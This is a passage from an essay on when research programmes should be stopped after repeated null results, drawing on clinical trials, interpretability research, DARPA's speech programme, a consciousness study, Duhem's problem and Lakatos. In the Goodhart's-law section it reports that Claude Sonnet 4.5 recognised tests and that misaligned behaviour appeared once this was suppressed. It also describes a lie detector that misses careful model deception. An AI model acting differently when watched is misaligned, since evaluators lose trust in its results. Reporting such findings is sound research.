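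The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 shows how a stopping decision can go wrong. In 2011, with a little under half the planned data, conditional power under the current trend was about 10%, and the trial stopped enrolling patients. Under the original assumption, it was 62%. An analysis the following year found that the drug had produced a statistically significant benefit. Other possible causes of the reversal include chance and a difference in how the disease was assessed. The interim analysis used the investigators' own assessments, while the final one used a central review.

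The original assumption has the opposite weakness, because a board that keeps assuming the hoped-for effect will take longer to stop testing an ineffective drug. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that when a treatment has no effect, calculations based on the current trend reach the stopping point sooner.

A research team must therefore write down the size of effect it expects, and its reasons, before it starts. Designers of a large trial can normally support their assumption with encouraging results from a smaller one, but the imaginary team has four null results. If it starts from its own estimate of a 1.7% chance that the fifth version works, the halfway score lowers that to about 0.4%, and the chance that the test will end in a pass is a little over 1%. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, called predictive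 power, which averages conditional power over the possible effects, weighted by how likely each one is.

Monitoring boards also ask whether a null result at the end would still be informative. In one trial of blood-thinning drugs for COVID-19 outpatients, researchers expected 4% to 8% of untreated patients to suffer a serious event such as a clot or death. The trial stopped after only five events among 558 patients across all four groups, because it could no longer show whether the drugs worked. But a board may continue a trial that will almost certainly give a null result if doctors already use the treatment and would stop only if the evidence were strong. A null result from the imaginary team's fifth version might be worth having if five other laboratories were about to try the same thing.

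Clinical researchers do not always follow their own methods for stopping trials early. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* for futility found that two-thirds of the trials it covered gave no statistical details to support the claim of futility.

### Time limits for exploratory work

A clinical trial has one planned measurement, but researchers exploring a new subject often don't yet know what to measure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, contains a rule for this situation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain the behaviour of neural networks by examining their weights and internal activity. The team had found it easy to pursue an interesting question for months without learning anything that mattered.

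Its solution is to fix the length of the exploration in advance, which it calls time-boxing. The team gives a new direction about two weeks to show promise, and moves on if nothing encouraging has turned up by then. During that time researchers follow their curiosity, but every few days they ask whether they have found anything. At the end they talk to someone outside the project and look for a proxy task, a measurable task used to check whether research is moving toward a goal that cannot be tested directly. If they haven't found one but want to continue, they may extend the exploration once, again for a fixed time. If they still have no proxy task after that, they should stop.

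The proxy task can come after the discovery. In one project, researchers found internal features that seemed to mark whether a language model knew facts about a person or thing. They then tested the features by strengthening or weakening them, which could make the model invent facts or say it did not know the answers to simple questions. The Google DeepMind team wants this kind of evidence about the model's behaviour. It would not be satisfied with a claim that a feature "represents" something, which only other interpretability researchers could assess. The team says that without such tasks it could hardly have decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into understandable parts.

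Two weeks is a sensible limit only if a good direction would usually produce promising results in that time. Suppose that 30% of directions are good, and that half of the good ones, and none of the others, produce promising results within two weeks. After two weeks without such results, the probability that a direction is good falls to 18%, and after two more it falls to about 10%. If only one good direction in ten would produce promising results in two weeks, the first two weeks without them lower the probability from 30% to just 28%, and a team that stopped then would be discarding ideas almost at random.

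Google DeepMind accepts that the period should be longer for work with slower feedback, such as the design of new kinds of neural network. It also describes an exception, Jack Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic, which starts from a question and experiments freely until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. Researchers on one project he supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. They found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to this character and used it to derive measurable tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate.

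Google DeepMind attributes the group's success partly to its judgement about which threads to follow and partly to early access to new models that almost nobody else has examined, where there is nearly always something to find. It doubts many of its readers are in that position, though most researchers probably believe their own judgement is good enough.

The strongest objection, which the team itself raises, is that the most important discoveries may come from long, undirected exploration. Its members disagree about how much of this exploration there should be. They reply that a researcher may treat the two weeks as a time to check progress, and may then try another approach to the same problem. The time limit therefore ends an approach without ending the programme. The evidence for the limit is the team's own experience and a handful of projects. It includes no comparison of teams with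 and without a time limit.

### Speech understanding: the targets met, the funding gone

Stating criteria in advance does not guarantee that they will settle anything. In 1971, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, then often still called ARPA) began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand connected speech. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the agency had first asked a group of experts for a system within three years. It was to have a 10,000-word vocabulary and cope with any number of speakers and noisy sound in real time. The experts said this was impossible and offered a more modest system in five years.

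The experts made the new targets unusually specific. The system had to understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, running on a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions a second. The experts allowed an artificial grammar that limited the sentences a speaker could use.

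In September 1976, Reddy's group demonstrated Harpy, which had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misunderstood 5% of sentences and ran about ten times faster than the target. Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI research to come true on time and within budget.

The programme ended anyway. Ten months before the demonstration, Major Carlstrom, speaking for DARPA at the workshop, had told researchers that the programme would end in another year, that money was very tight, and that the agency would probably find it hard to fund the work at the same level. DARPA's director listed speech understanding under "Programs terminated" in the plans he gave Congress for the 1978 fiscal year.

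The agreement had set out what the researchers must achieve but did not commit the agency to anything if they succeeded. The five years ran out. In the same statement the director said he owed Congress answers to four questions about the agency's work: what it was trying to do, what was new in the approach, what difference success would make, and what it would cost, with the key milestones. These are good questions, but none covers what will happen when a programme reaches its last milestone.

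The targets also left it unclear what Harpy's success meant. Hearsay-II, another system from Reddy's group, misunderstood 16% of sentences with the simple grammar that Harpy used, and 26% with a more complex one. Harpy depended on templates made for each speaker, and when the group tested it on spoken digits with templates meant for any speaker, word errors rose from 2% to 7%. Harpy's designers had met every target within the rules, but a funder who wanted a machine that could follow ordinary talk might still not know how much work remained. DARPA did not start another large speech programme until the 1980s.

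### Consciousness: criteria but no verdict

The Cogitate Consortium, an international group of consciousness researchers, set its criteria more carefully than DARPA did. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of opposing theories design a test together with neutral researchers and commit in advance to their theories' predictions. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the design in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results.

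One of the theories, integrated information theory, holds that consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think this network is mainly towards the back of the brain. The other, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

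*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment. Researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, in 102, and through electrodes already in the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For the two scanning methods, they refined their analysis on a third of the participants before applying it to the rest.

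Each theory passed some of its tests. For example, the researchers could tell from activity in both regions whether a person was looking at a face or an object. But each also failed a test that its supporters had agreed was important. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but the synchrony was brief. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern, though the same method detected it elsewhere in the brain.

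Neither theory's supporters accepted that it was finished. Supporters of integrated information theory objected that the final analysis had departed from the plan by including electrodes that had responded only briefly, which might partly explain why the synchrony was brief. Supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes. The consortium declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

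The criteria did not settle the dispute, partly because the experiment tested where and when brain activity occurs, since current methods can hardly test the mathematical or computational core of either theory. The brain regions each theory names are auxiliary assumptions, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change them and keep the core. The consortium had set pass and fail conditions for each prediction and given some predictions more weight than others, but it had no formula for combining them into a judgement on a whole theory, and nobody had agreed to give up anything if a prediction failed.

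The criteria were still useful, since neither side could deny having made the predictions that failed, and each now has a specific problem to solve. But seven years after the planning began, a funder still could not have learned which theory to stop supporting. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of both theories in monkeys and mice.

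### How thresholds get gamed

If a programme's survival depends on a number, its members will work to improve the number, which makes it a less reliable measure. This effect is known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a language model only when the model's written reasoning contains an open admission, such as "I should lie now". The detector might score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every case of more careful deception.

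A team can report a useless method as a success without being dishonest. A useless method has about a one in forty chance of passing the imaginary team's test. If the team tries twenty useless variants on the same tasks and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The judge can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret and scoring only one version.

Researchers should sometimes avoid aiming at the final result. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team altered the model's internal activity to suppress that recognition, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The team could legitimately work on improving the suppression. But if it had searched for the alteration that produced the most misbehaviour, the 8% would have reflected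 only how hard it had searched.

A proxy task can also stop measuring progress towards the real goal. Google DeepMind advises researchers to check for this regularly and to change the task when it happens. This is good advice, but it gives a failing team a legitimate-sounding reason to avoid its own stopping condition. The team should be allowed to change the task only with the judge's agreement, and only before anyone has seen the result that the change would affect.

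Thresholds are hardest to game when they depend on something the team does not control. Foghorn's depended on the price of fuel, which laboratory work could not change. The saved notes in the imaginary team's test have a similar effect, because the altered model has to improve to keep up as other researchers make ordinary models better at using notes.

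## What a run of null results counts against

A team with a good stopping condition can tell whether its latest version failed, but not whether to blame the programme's hard core or an auxiliary assumption. It should respond differently in each case.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded in 1906 that a failed experiment shows at least one of the propositions behind the prediction to be false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). A physicist can blame the theory only if she is sure of everything else, and her conclusion is only as sound as that confidence. Interpretability researchers, for example, disagree about what the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders tested.

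### Newton and the moon

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling argued that probability can show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and how much in the assumptions used to test it. His example was a slow acceleration in the moon's motion. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained it, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept their confidence in Newton's theory. They gave up the assumption, which they had thought plausible, that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

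To find out whether this was dogmatism or good reasoning, Dorling estimated what a typical astronomer of the time believed. Newton's theory (T) had a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides and similar influences (H) had 0.6, and neither depended on the other. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explains the other figures he needed, which are the probabilities of the observed acceleration (E) in each of four cases:

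| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| T true | 0 | 0.05 |
| T false | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The zero is there because T and H together rule out E. If H is false, some poorly understood influence is at work, and Dorling put the chance that it would produce an acceleration of the right size and direction at 1 in 20. If T is false and H is true, a rival theory has to produce the acceleration unaided. Hardly any rival could, so Dorling gave those that could a fiftieth of the belief in all the rivals, and 1/50 × 1/20 is 0.001. The rest is Bayes's rule:

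P(E if T is true) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

P(E if T is false) = 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0206

P(E) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0206 = 0.02006

P(T after E) = 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.02006 = 0.897

P(E if H is true) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

P(H after E) = 0.6 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.02006 = 0.003

Belief in Newton's theory barely changes, while belief in the auxiliary assumption falls sharply. The astronomers were right, because the tides do slow the earth's rotation, and the lengthening day makes the moon seem to speed up.

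Dorling found that the higher starting probability of Newton's theory mattered much less to its survival than he had first supposed. If T starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56 and H still falls to 0.07. The theory survived mainly because its rivals could not explain the acceleration either. If they had explained it as easily as an unknown influence did (0.05 in place of 0.001), T would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.13, and H only from 0.9 to 0.78.

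### Why a null result is different

The main rival to a programme's hard core is usually the claim that the idea does not work, and if that claim is true, every null result is certain. A team whose experiments keep failing therefore cannot count on the protection that Newton's theory had. Dorling drew a similar contrast with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline. They rose instead, and because rival theories could easily explain the rise, the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

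The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), gave a formula for cases in which a failure shows only that T and H are not both true. If the two are independent, it is:

P(T after the failure) = P(T) × (1 − P(H)) ÷ (1 − P(T) × P(H))

The formula suits most null results, but not the moon's acceleration, which was also hard for Newton's rivals to explain. The damage to the hard core depends on how sure the team was of its auxiliary assumptions. After a null result, a hard core with a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.44 if the team gave those assumptions a 20% chance of all being right, and to 0.09 if it gave them a 90% chance.

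The main objection to such calculations is that their users can choose the priors (the probabilities before the test) to get the verdict they want. Mayo calls the moon example "Dorling's Homework Problem", because the task is to find numbers that yield an answer already known. If the numbers for T and H were swapped, the same arithmetic would count heavily against Newton's theory. Strevens's formula is open to the same objection, since its output depends entirely on two priors. Dorling replied that the verdict holds under large changes in the numbers. If H starts at 0.99 and T at 0.9, T still falls only to 0.75, while H falls to 0.165. This answers the charge of fine-tuning well, but it cannot show that an astronomer of the time would have accepted the figure of one-fiftieth.

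Mayo proposes instead to test the auxiliary assumptions separately, by methods that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. When some results from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight, Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. His well-known belief in Einstein's theory made his opponents more suspicious, but he made his case with a detailed analysis of the data. Where no such test exists, Mayo thinks scientists should sometimes conclude that they don't yet know where the error is.

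She is right that this is how scientists decide what to blame. But a separate test costs money, and a team needs at least a rough probability to decide whether to pay for it. If the team writes down its priors and the stopping condition before the test, it cannot choose them afterwards, although the priors can still be wrong.

### Ten failures with one cause

Suppose a programme's hard core has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each variant has a 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, every variant fails. If the failures are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the core is right by 0.8. The probability that it is right falls to about 25% after five failures and about 10% after ten.

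A shared obstacle is one missing ingredient that makes every variant of an approach fail at once, even if its hard core is right. If the core is right, let there be a 50% chance that such an obstacle exists. Then:

P(n failures if the core is right) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

This is 0.66 for five failures and 0.55 for ten, so belief in the core is 0.40 and then 0.36. However many variants fail, the probability never drops below 0.5, and belief never drops below one third. Other assumptions about the obstacle give other limits:

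| Chance of a shared obstacle | Chance that the first variant works | Belief after 5 failures | Belief after 10 | Lowest possible belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

This is an argument against building an eleventh variant, even though the core could still be right. With a 50% prior chance of an obstacle, the first variant had a 5% chance of working and the eleventh has 0.7%. The belief threshold applies to the work the team is about to do. If that work would not remove an obstacle, the relevant probability is 0.035, the chance that the core is right and nothing blocks it, rather than 0.36, the chance that the core is right.

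A variant that removes the obstacle has a 7% chance of working, ten times the chance of another variant that keeps it. Its failure would also be more informative. Five more failures of variants with the obstacle would lower belief in the core from 0.36 to 0.34, whereas five failures of variants without it would lower belief to 0.15.

The same limit applies to favourable evidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that even a small chance of a fault common to all the measurements makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that further agreement can eventually reduce confidence. Software testers have the same problem. When a program passes every test, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out, the tests may never have reached the faulty part, or the checker may have failed to report errors. More passes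 of the same kind add little until the testers have ruled out those possibilities.

### The search for Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic. For 31 days, until the batteries would have run out, ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. In August searchers used sonar in an area the ships had not covered. In 2010 they used it again, mostly in a rectangle that oceanographers had calculated from the drift of bodies and debris. Neither sonar search found the wreck.

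French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to work out where the wreck was likely to be, given the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes their method, which was to multiply the probability of each location by the chance that the searches would have missed a wreck there, and then rescale the results to sum to one. A month of listening for the beacons would rule out most of the area covered if they were working, but nothing if they had failed. The resulting maps pointed to the area around the aircraft's last known position, and in April 2011 searchers using sonar found the wreck there within a week. The ships had covered the right place in 2009, but the beacons had failed.

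The statistician A. H. Welsh notes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated that area as already ruled out. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, concedes that his group should have handled the beacons differently. The group gave the investigators two maps, one for working beacons and one for failed ones. A single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the beacons' condition would also have shown how likely it was that the beacons had failed. In the example of the ten variants, the same kind of calculation raises the chance of an obstacle, given that the core is right, from 50% to 90%.

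The searchers had one advantage over most research teams, because they knew that there was a wreck to find.

### Checking a null result

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) counts a negative result as useful only if the researchers have ruled out a faulty implementation, poor optimisation, an unfair baseline and too little effort. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, sorts failures into those caused by bad method, those in which a sound experiment found nothing, and ambiguous ones that could be either. Five checks help to sort a team's failures this way.

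A team should first ask whether its test could have detected success. The statistical power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. In the previous section, a test with 200 tasks had less than a one in five chance of detecting a real gain of 5 points. If the variants in the example had been tested with a power of one in five, each failure would have multiplied the odds by 0.96 instead of 0.8. Ten failures would then have left belief in the core at 0.40, even with no shared obstacle. The team can address this by retesting existing versions on more tasks, which usually takes less work than building another version.

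*Phantom Gains* (2026) illustrates the calculation with a test of whether models trained on their own answers had learned to solve problems that were previously beyond them. Each model tried each problem 128 times. With one evaluation of the untrained model for comparison, a trained model had to solve a problem seven times before the test could detect a change. Pooling eleven evaluations of the untrained model cut this to two. For a model with a 2.4% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, this raised the chance of detection from about 4% to 80%.

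A positive control, a test on an effect already known to be real, does not replace a power calculation. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of physiological responses to sound, the controls passed and the result was a clean null. The researchers then calculated that, with 30 trials per person, the analysis of individuals could not have detected any plausible effect.

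The second check concerns the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. If the team spent months tuning the baseline and a week tuning its own method, the null result may be false. The team should then repeat the comparison with equal effort on both. If its method lost to a baseline that nobody had tuned, the result is worse for the hard core than it looks. Weak baselines seem common. Lee cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

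The early successes that persuaded a failing team to start may have had the same flaw. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-examined several attempts to improve a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One project had reported gains of 10–15% on mathematics tests, but in the replication neither it nor most of the others significantly beat the original model. A team whose founding result fails to replicate should lower its prior for the hard core as well as count its own failures.

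Next, the team should verify the implementation, for example by using the same code to reproduce an already confirmed result. If it finds a serious bug, the affected runs were not null results, and the team should reverse any changes it made to its beliefs because of them. If the code is sound, the null results count more heavily against the core and the remaining assumptions. Usually some doubt will remain, and the team should report it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it. Its main result was null. The researchers ruled out two ways in which their measure could have hidden an effect but left open a third, which they noted cast equal doubt on their one positive result.

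The fourth check is scale, the most popular excuse for null results in AI because neural networks long lacked enough data and computing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes trying reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. These models consistently failed to improve on the AIME mathematics competition, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The company then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights, and the method worked. The largest went from solving 15.6% of the problems to 77.9%.

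DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the model, but this was only partly right. The same paper reports that a different model with 7 billion weights, specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists successes by other groups on models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, though the smallest had already learned from DeepSeek's finished model. The models DeepSeek switched between differed in more than size, so its success could not show which change mattered, but it was enough to justify continuing. If a method also fails at a scale where comparable methods succeed, the team can no longer explain the failure by the model's limited capacity.

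The last check is whether the failures differed in kind. The imaginary team changed its rule for choosing weights every year but always used the same size of model and the same training code. A shared obstacle, if there is one, is more likely to be something that stayed the same through every failure than something the team varied widely. Failures with the same symptom, like the repetition in DeepSeek's small models, suggest a common cause, though that cause may be that the core is wrong. If the models, data and code all varied, the failures are closer to independent, and the faster fall to 0.10 is the better guide.

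### When the obstacle is an excuse

A team can always propose a shared obstacle. If larger models fail, it can blame the data, and then the training time. Suppose the team in the example removes its obstacle, fails five more times, and its belief falls to 0.15. If it then decides there was a 50% chance of a second obstacle, its belief rises to 0.27 without any new experiments.

The team should therefore have to name the obstacle, say how it would test it, and estimate the resources the test would need. "The method needs more scale" is too vague, because no failure could count against it. "The method fails in models with fewer than 30 billion weights" is specific enough, if the team also writes down how much its confidence will drop if the method fails in a larger model too. DeepSeek named the obstacles well when it abandoned a method that searched through possible partial answers the way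 game-playing programs search through moves. It explained that language offers far more possible continuations than chess, and that it was hard to train a model to judge which partial answers were promising. It added that the failure did not show the method could not work. Another team could tell from this explanation what would have to change before a new attempt made sense.

The imaginary team's four failures left its central idea with just under a 6% chance of being correct. If there was a 50% chance that a shared obstacle would block a correct idea, that figure rises to 13%, but the chance that a fifth version of the same kind works falls from 1.7% to 0.8%. If the possible obstacle is the size of the model and a larger one would certainly remove it, a version in the larger model has a 4% chance of working. That is about five times as high as 0.8%, so the larger test is better value if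 it costs less than about five times as much. For the larger test to be worth running, success would still have to be worth at least 25 times its cost.

A team that puts the chance of an obstacle very high must also accept that it should have worked on the obstacle before building any variants. In the example, a 90% chance of an obstacle would have left the first of the ten variants with a 1% chance of success.

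Sometimes a team can name an obstacle and describe the test but cannot afford it, or needs an instrument that does not exist yet, as Copernicus's followers needed better telescopes. The hard core may then still deserve a fair amount of belief, even though further variants are not worth funding. The team should shelve the programme and record which obstacle must be removed before anyone tries again.

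## Telling a degenerating programme from a slow one

When a team blames an auxiliary assumption for a failure, it changes the assumption and tries again. Over a few years, these changes form a series. Lakatos judged a programme by that series and gave little weight to any single failure, so his test can distinguish between two programmes that have failed equally often.

### Two conditions

Lakatos set two conditions for a progressive research programme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version of its theory predicts something the previous version did not, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. A programme that fails either condition is degenerating.

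Lakatos wanted a new prediction at every step but required confirmation only "intermittently", so that scientists would have time to develop an idea. A programme can therefore progress even if experiments refute every version of its theory, as long as each version corrects the last and some lead to unexpected discoveries.

He also described two heuristics that guide how researchers in a programme respond to failure. The negative heuristic is a rule against blaming the hard core, and the positive heuristic is a rough plan for improving the auxiliary assumptions. When a planet strayed from its expected path, Newton's followers looked for another body pulling on it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations from the orbit of Uranus had placed it. When Mercury also strayed, they followed the same plan and proposed a planet inside its orbit, but nobody ever found one.

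A team with a positive heuristic can usually say what it will try if the next version fails, rather than waiting for the failure to think of a remedy.

### What counts as a new prediction

Lakatos's favourite example was Halley's comet. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) recounts that when Newton published his theory of gravitation, most people took comets for a warning from an angry God, while Kepler had a little-known theory that they travelled in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets move in ellipses and must therefore return. Edmond Halley observed a short stretch of one comet's path and calculated when it would come back. It returned on time, after both he and Newton had died.

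Halley's prediction of the comet's return counted as theoretical progress as soon as he made it, although the confirmation took more than fifty years. A programme can be this slow without degenerating if its predictions are on record and somebody knows when they can be tested. Newton's programme also had other successes in the meantime.

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as new only if it concerned an unknown fact that neither earlier versions of the theory nor any rival predicted. This rule awkwardly gave Einstein's programme no credit for explaining Mercury's odd motion with general relativity, because astronomers had known about the motion for decades. Lakatos's collaborator Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if no rival predicts it and the programme's founders did not design the hard core to explain it. Mercury's motion then counted, because Einstein had been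 working on different problems. Lakatos accepted the amendment in his last paper.

Zahar's version is fairer but harder to apply, because you need the researchers' own notes to find out what they were trying to explain, while anyone can look up when a fact became known.

Lakatos's example of a failed programme was Marxism. Its early predictions were bold. The working class would grow poorer, the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country, and socialist countries would have no conflicts with one another. These predictions made the programme theoretically progressive, but all of them failed, so it was empirically degenerating. Later, in Lakatos's account, Marxists stopped making new predictions and only explained the failures, so the programme was degenerating theoretically as well. For example, they devised a theory of imperialism to account for rising living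 standards, and found explanations for the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague.

Lakatos had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before the regime imprisoned him, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a criterion that would leave Soviet Marxism outside science, so he was not a neutral judge. An assessor who chooses which predictions to list can largely determine the verdict on a programme. She should therefore list every change in the programme, whether or not it suits her case.

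### Marking a record

To apply the test, a team writes down the programme's hard core. It then lists every change it has made, along with the failure that prompted the change and any new prediction the team recorded before testing. A change counts towards progress if it came with such a prediction, and is a repair otherwise.

A programme's hard core is difficult to write down. Lakatos admitted that historians can identify it only with hindsight. The philosopher Alan Musgrave also objected that scientists do not always protect it. Some of Newton's followers, for instance, suggested changing the law of gravitation itself. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, agrees with Musgrave and does not solve the problem of identifying the core. A team can avoid some of the difficulty by writing down its core at the start, before it has a reason to change the definition.

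Suppose that the imaginary team shares its central idea with a second laboratory. Both have built four versions, and none of the eight models has done better on later tasks than an unaltered copy. Their records since the first version look like this:

| Laboratory | Version | Reason for the change | New prediction, written before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team | 2 | The model lost old knowledge, so a new rule picked fewer weights | None | |
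| The team | 3 | The rule had picked the wrong weights | None | |
| The team | 4 | The rule had picked too few weights | None | |
| Second laboratory | 2 | New facts seemed to overwrite one another | The model will lose facts about similar subjects sooner than facts about unrelated ones | True |
| Second laboratory | 3 | Similar facts needed separate weights | Resetting the weights for one fact will erase that fact and no other | False |
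| Second laboratory | 4 | Each fact was spread over more weights than expected | A fact learned in three different wordings will last longer than one repeated three times in the same words | True |

Both laboratories expected every version to score better than the last, so this prediction is not new. The team has made three repairs, and the last of them partly reversed the first. Its programme is degenerating. The second laboratory's programme is progressive, although its models are no more useful than the team's.

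Bayes's rule shows why this difference matters. The four null scores lower the probability that the central idea is right from 20% to a little under 6%. Suppose each of the second laboratory's new predictions had a 60% chance of coming true if the idea is right and 10% if it is wrong. Each confirmed prediction then multiplies the odds by 6 and the failed one multiplies them by 0.44, which raises the probability to about 49%.

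The increase depends on the 10%. If the predicted results had a 50% chance of appearing even if the idea was wrong, each confirmation would multiply the odds by only 1.2. This is why Lakatos required that no rival predict the same thing. A team can apply this condition by asking a sceptical colleague, before the test, what she expects to happen. If she expects the same result, the prediction should not count.

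### Methods instead of theories

Engineers mostly try to make something work, so they may have few facts to predict. Lakatos faced a similar difficulty when he assessed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's programme, which was partly mathematical and predicted no observations. Carnap set out to show how far evidence can support a scientific theory but, in Lakatos's view, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. His supporters thought the programme was doing well because he kept solving problems, but it was moving away from its original aim. Lakatos did not mind a change of problem if the new one was more important. He objected to solving "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

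In engineering, the nearest equivalent of a new prediction is success on tasks that the designers did not build the method for. As in Zahar's amendment, the task may be old as long as nobody was aiming at it. Suppose that a program for analysing sentences fails on 50 of 500 examples, and its designers write 50 extra rules so that it handles all 500. If it still fails on about 50 of the next 500, the rules were repairs. If it fails on only 20, the designers have probably found something general. Critics of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules, have accused it of accumulating such repairs.

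A numerical forecast, such as how much a method will improve with ten times as much data, can also serve as a test if supporters of the existing method would forecast something different.

The team should choose the extra tasks before it builds the next version, or let an outside judge choose them, because a team that tries enough tasks will pass one by luck.

### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's test has no time limit. Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that this leaves it with no practical force, because an apparent decline may be the start of a much longer advance. Supporters of any failing programme can say that its recovery has not started yet, so the test never requires them to stop.

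Feyerabend thought that adding a time limit does not solve the problem. In the simple form of Karl Popper's philosophy, scientists reject a theory once a well-tested observation contradicts it. Lakatos had criticised this as too hasty, because a young theory may overcome its early difficulties. But the same reasoning applies when any time limit runs out. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

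One of Lakatos's own examples supports the objection. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and for a century better measurements confirmed the fraction. Then chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. A funder who had ended support for Prout's followers after fifty years would have stopped too early.

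Farrell's *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality* (1998) argues that Feyerabend rejected only universal and timeless standards, not all standards as readers often assume, and thought that what is rational depends on the circumstances. If this is right, the objection rules out a single deadline for all of science, but a particular team could still have good reasons to set its own.

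### Lakatos's reply

Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. He thought a scientist could stay with a degenerating programme if she admitted its poor record, but that editors and foundations should refuse to support her.

In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini presents the quarrel between Lakatos and Feyerabend as an imaginary dialogue assembled from their writings and those of their critics. It includes Musgrave's complaint that Lakatos is like a cookery writer who gives a recipe for pizza and then says readers may cook as they please if they keep a record of it. Feyerabend similarly complained that a thief does not become honest by announcing his thefts. He also thought Lakatos wanted it both ways, since a scientist whom nobody will publish or fund is not really free to continue.

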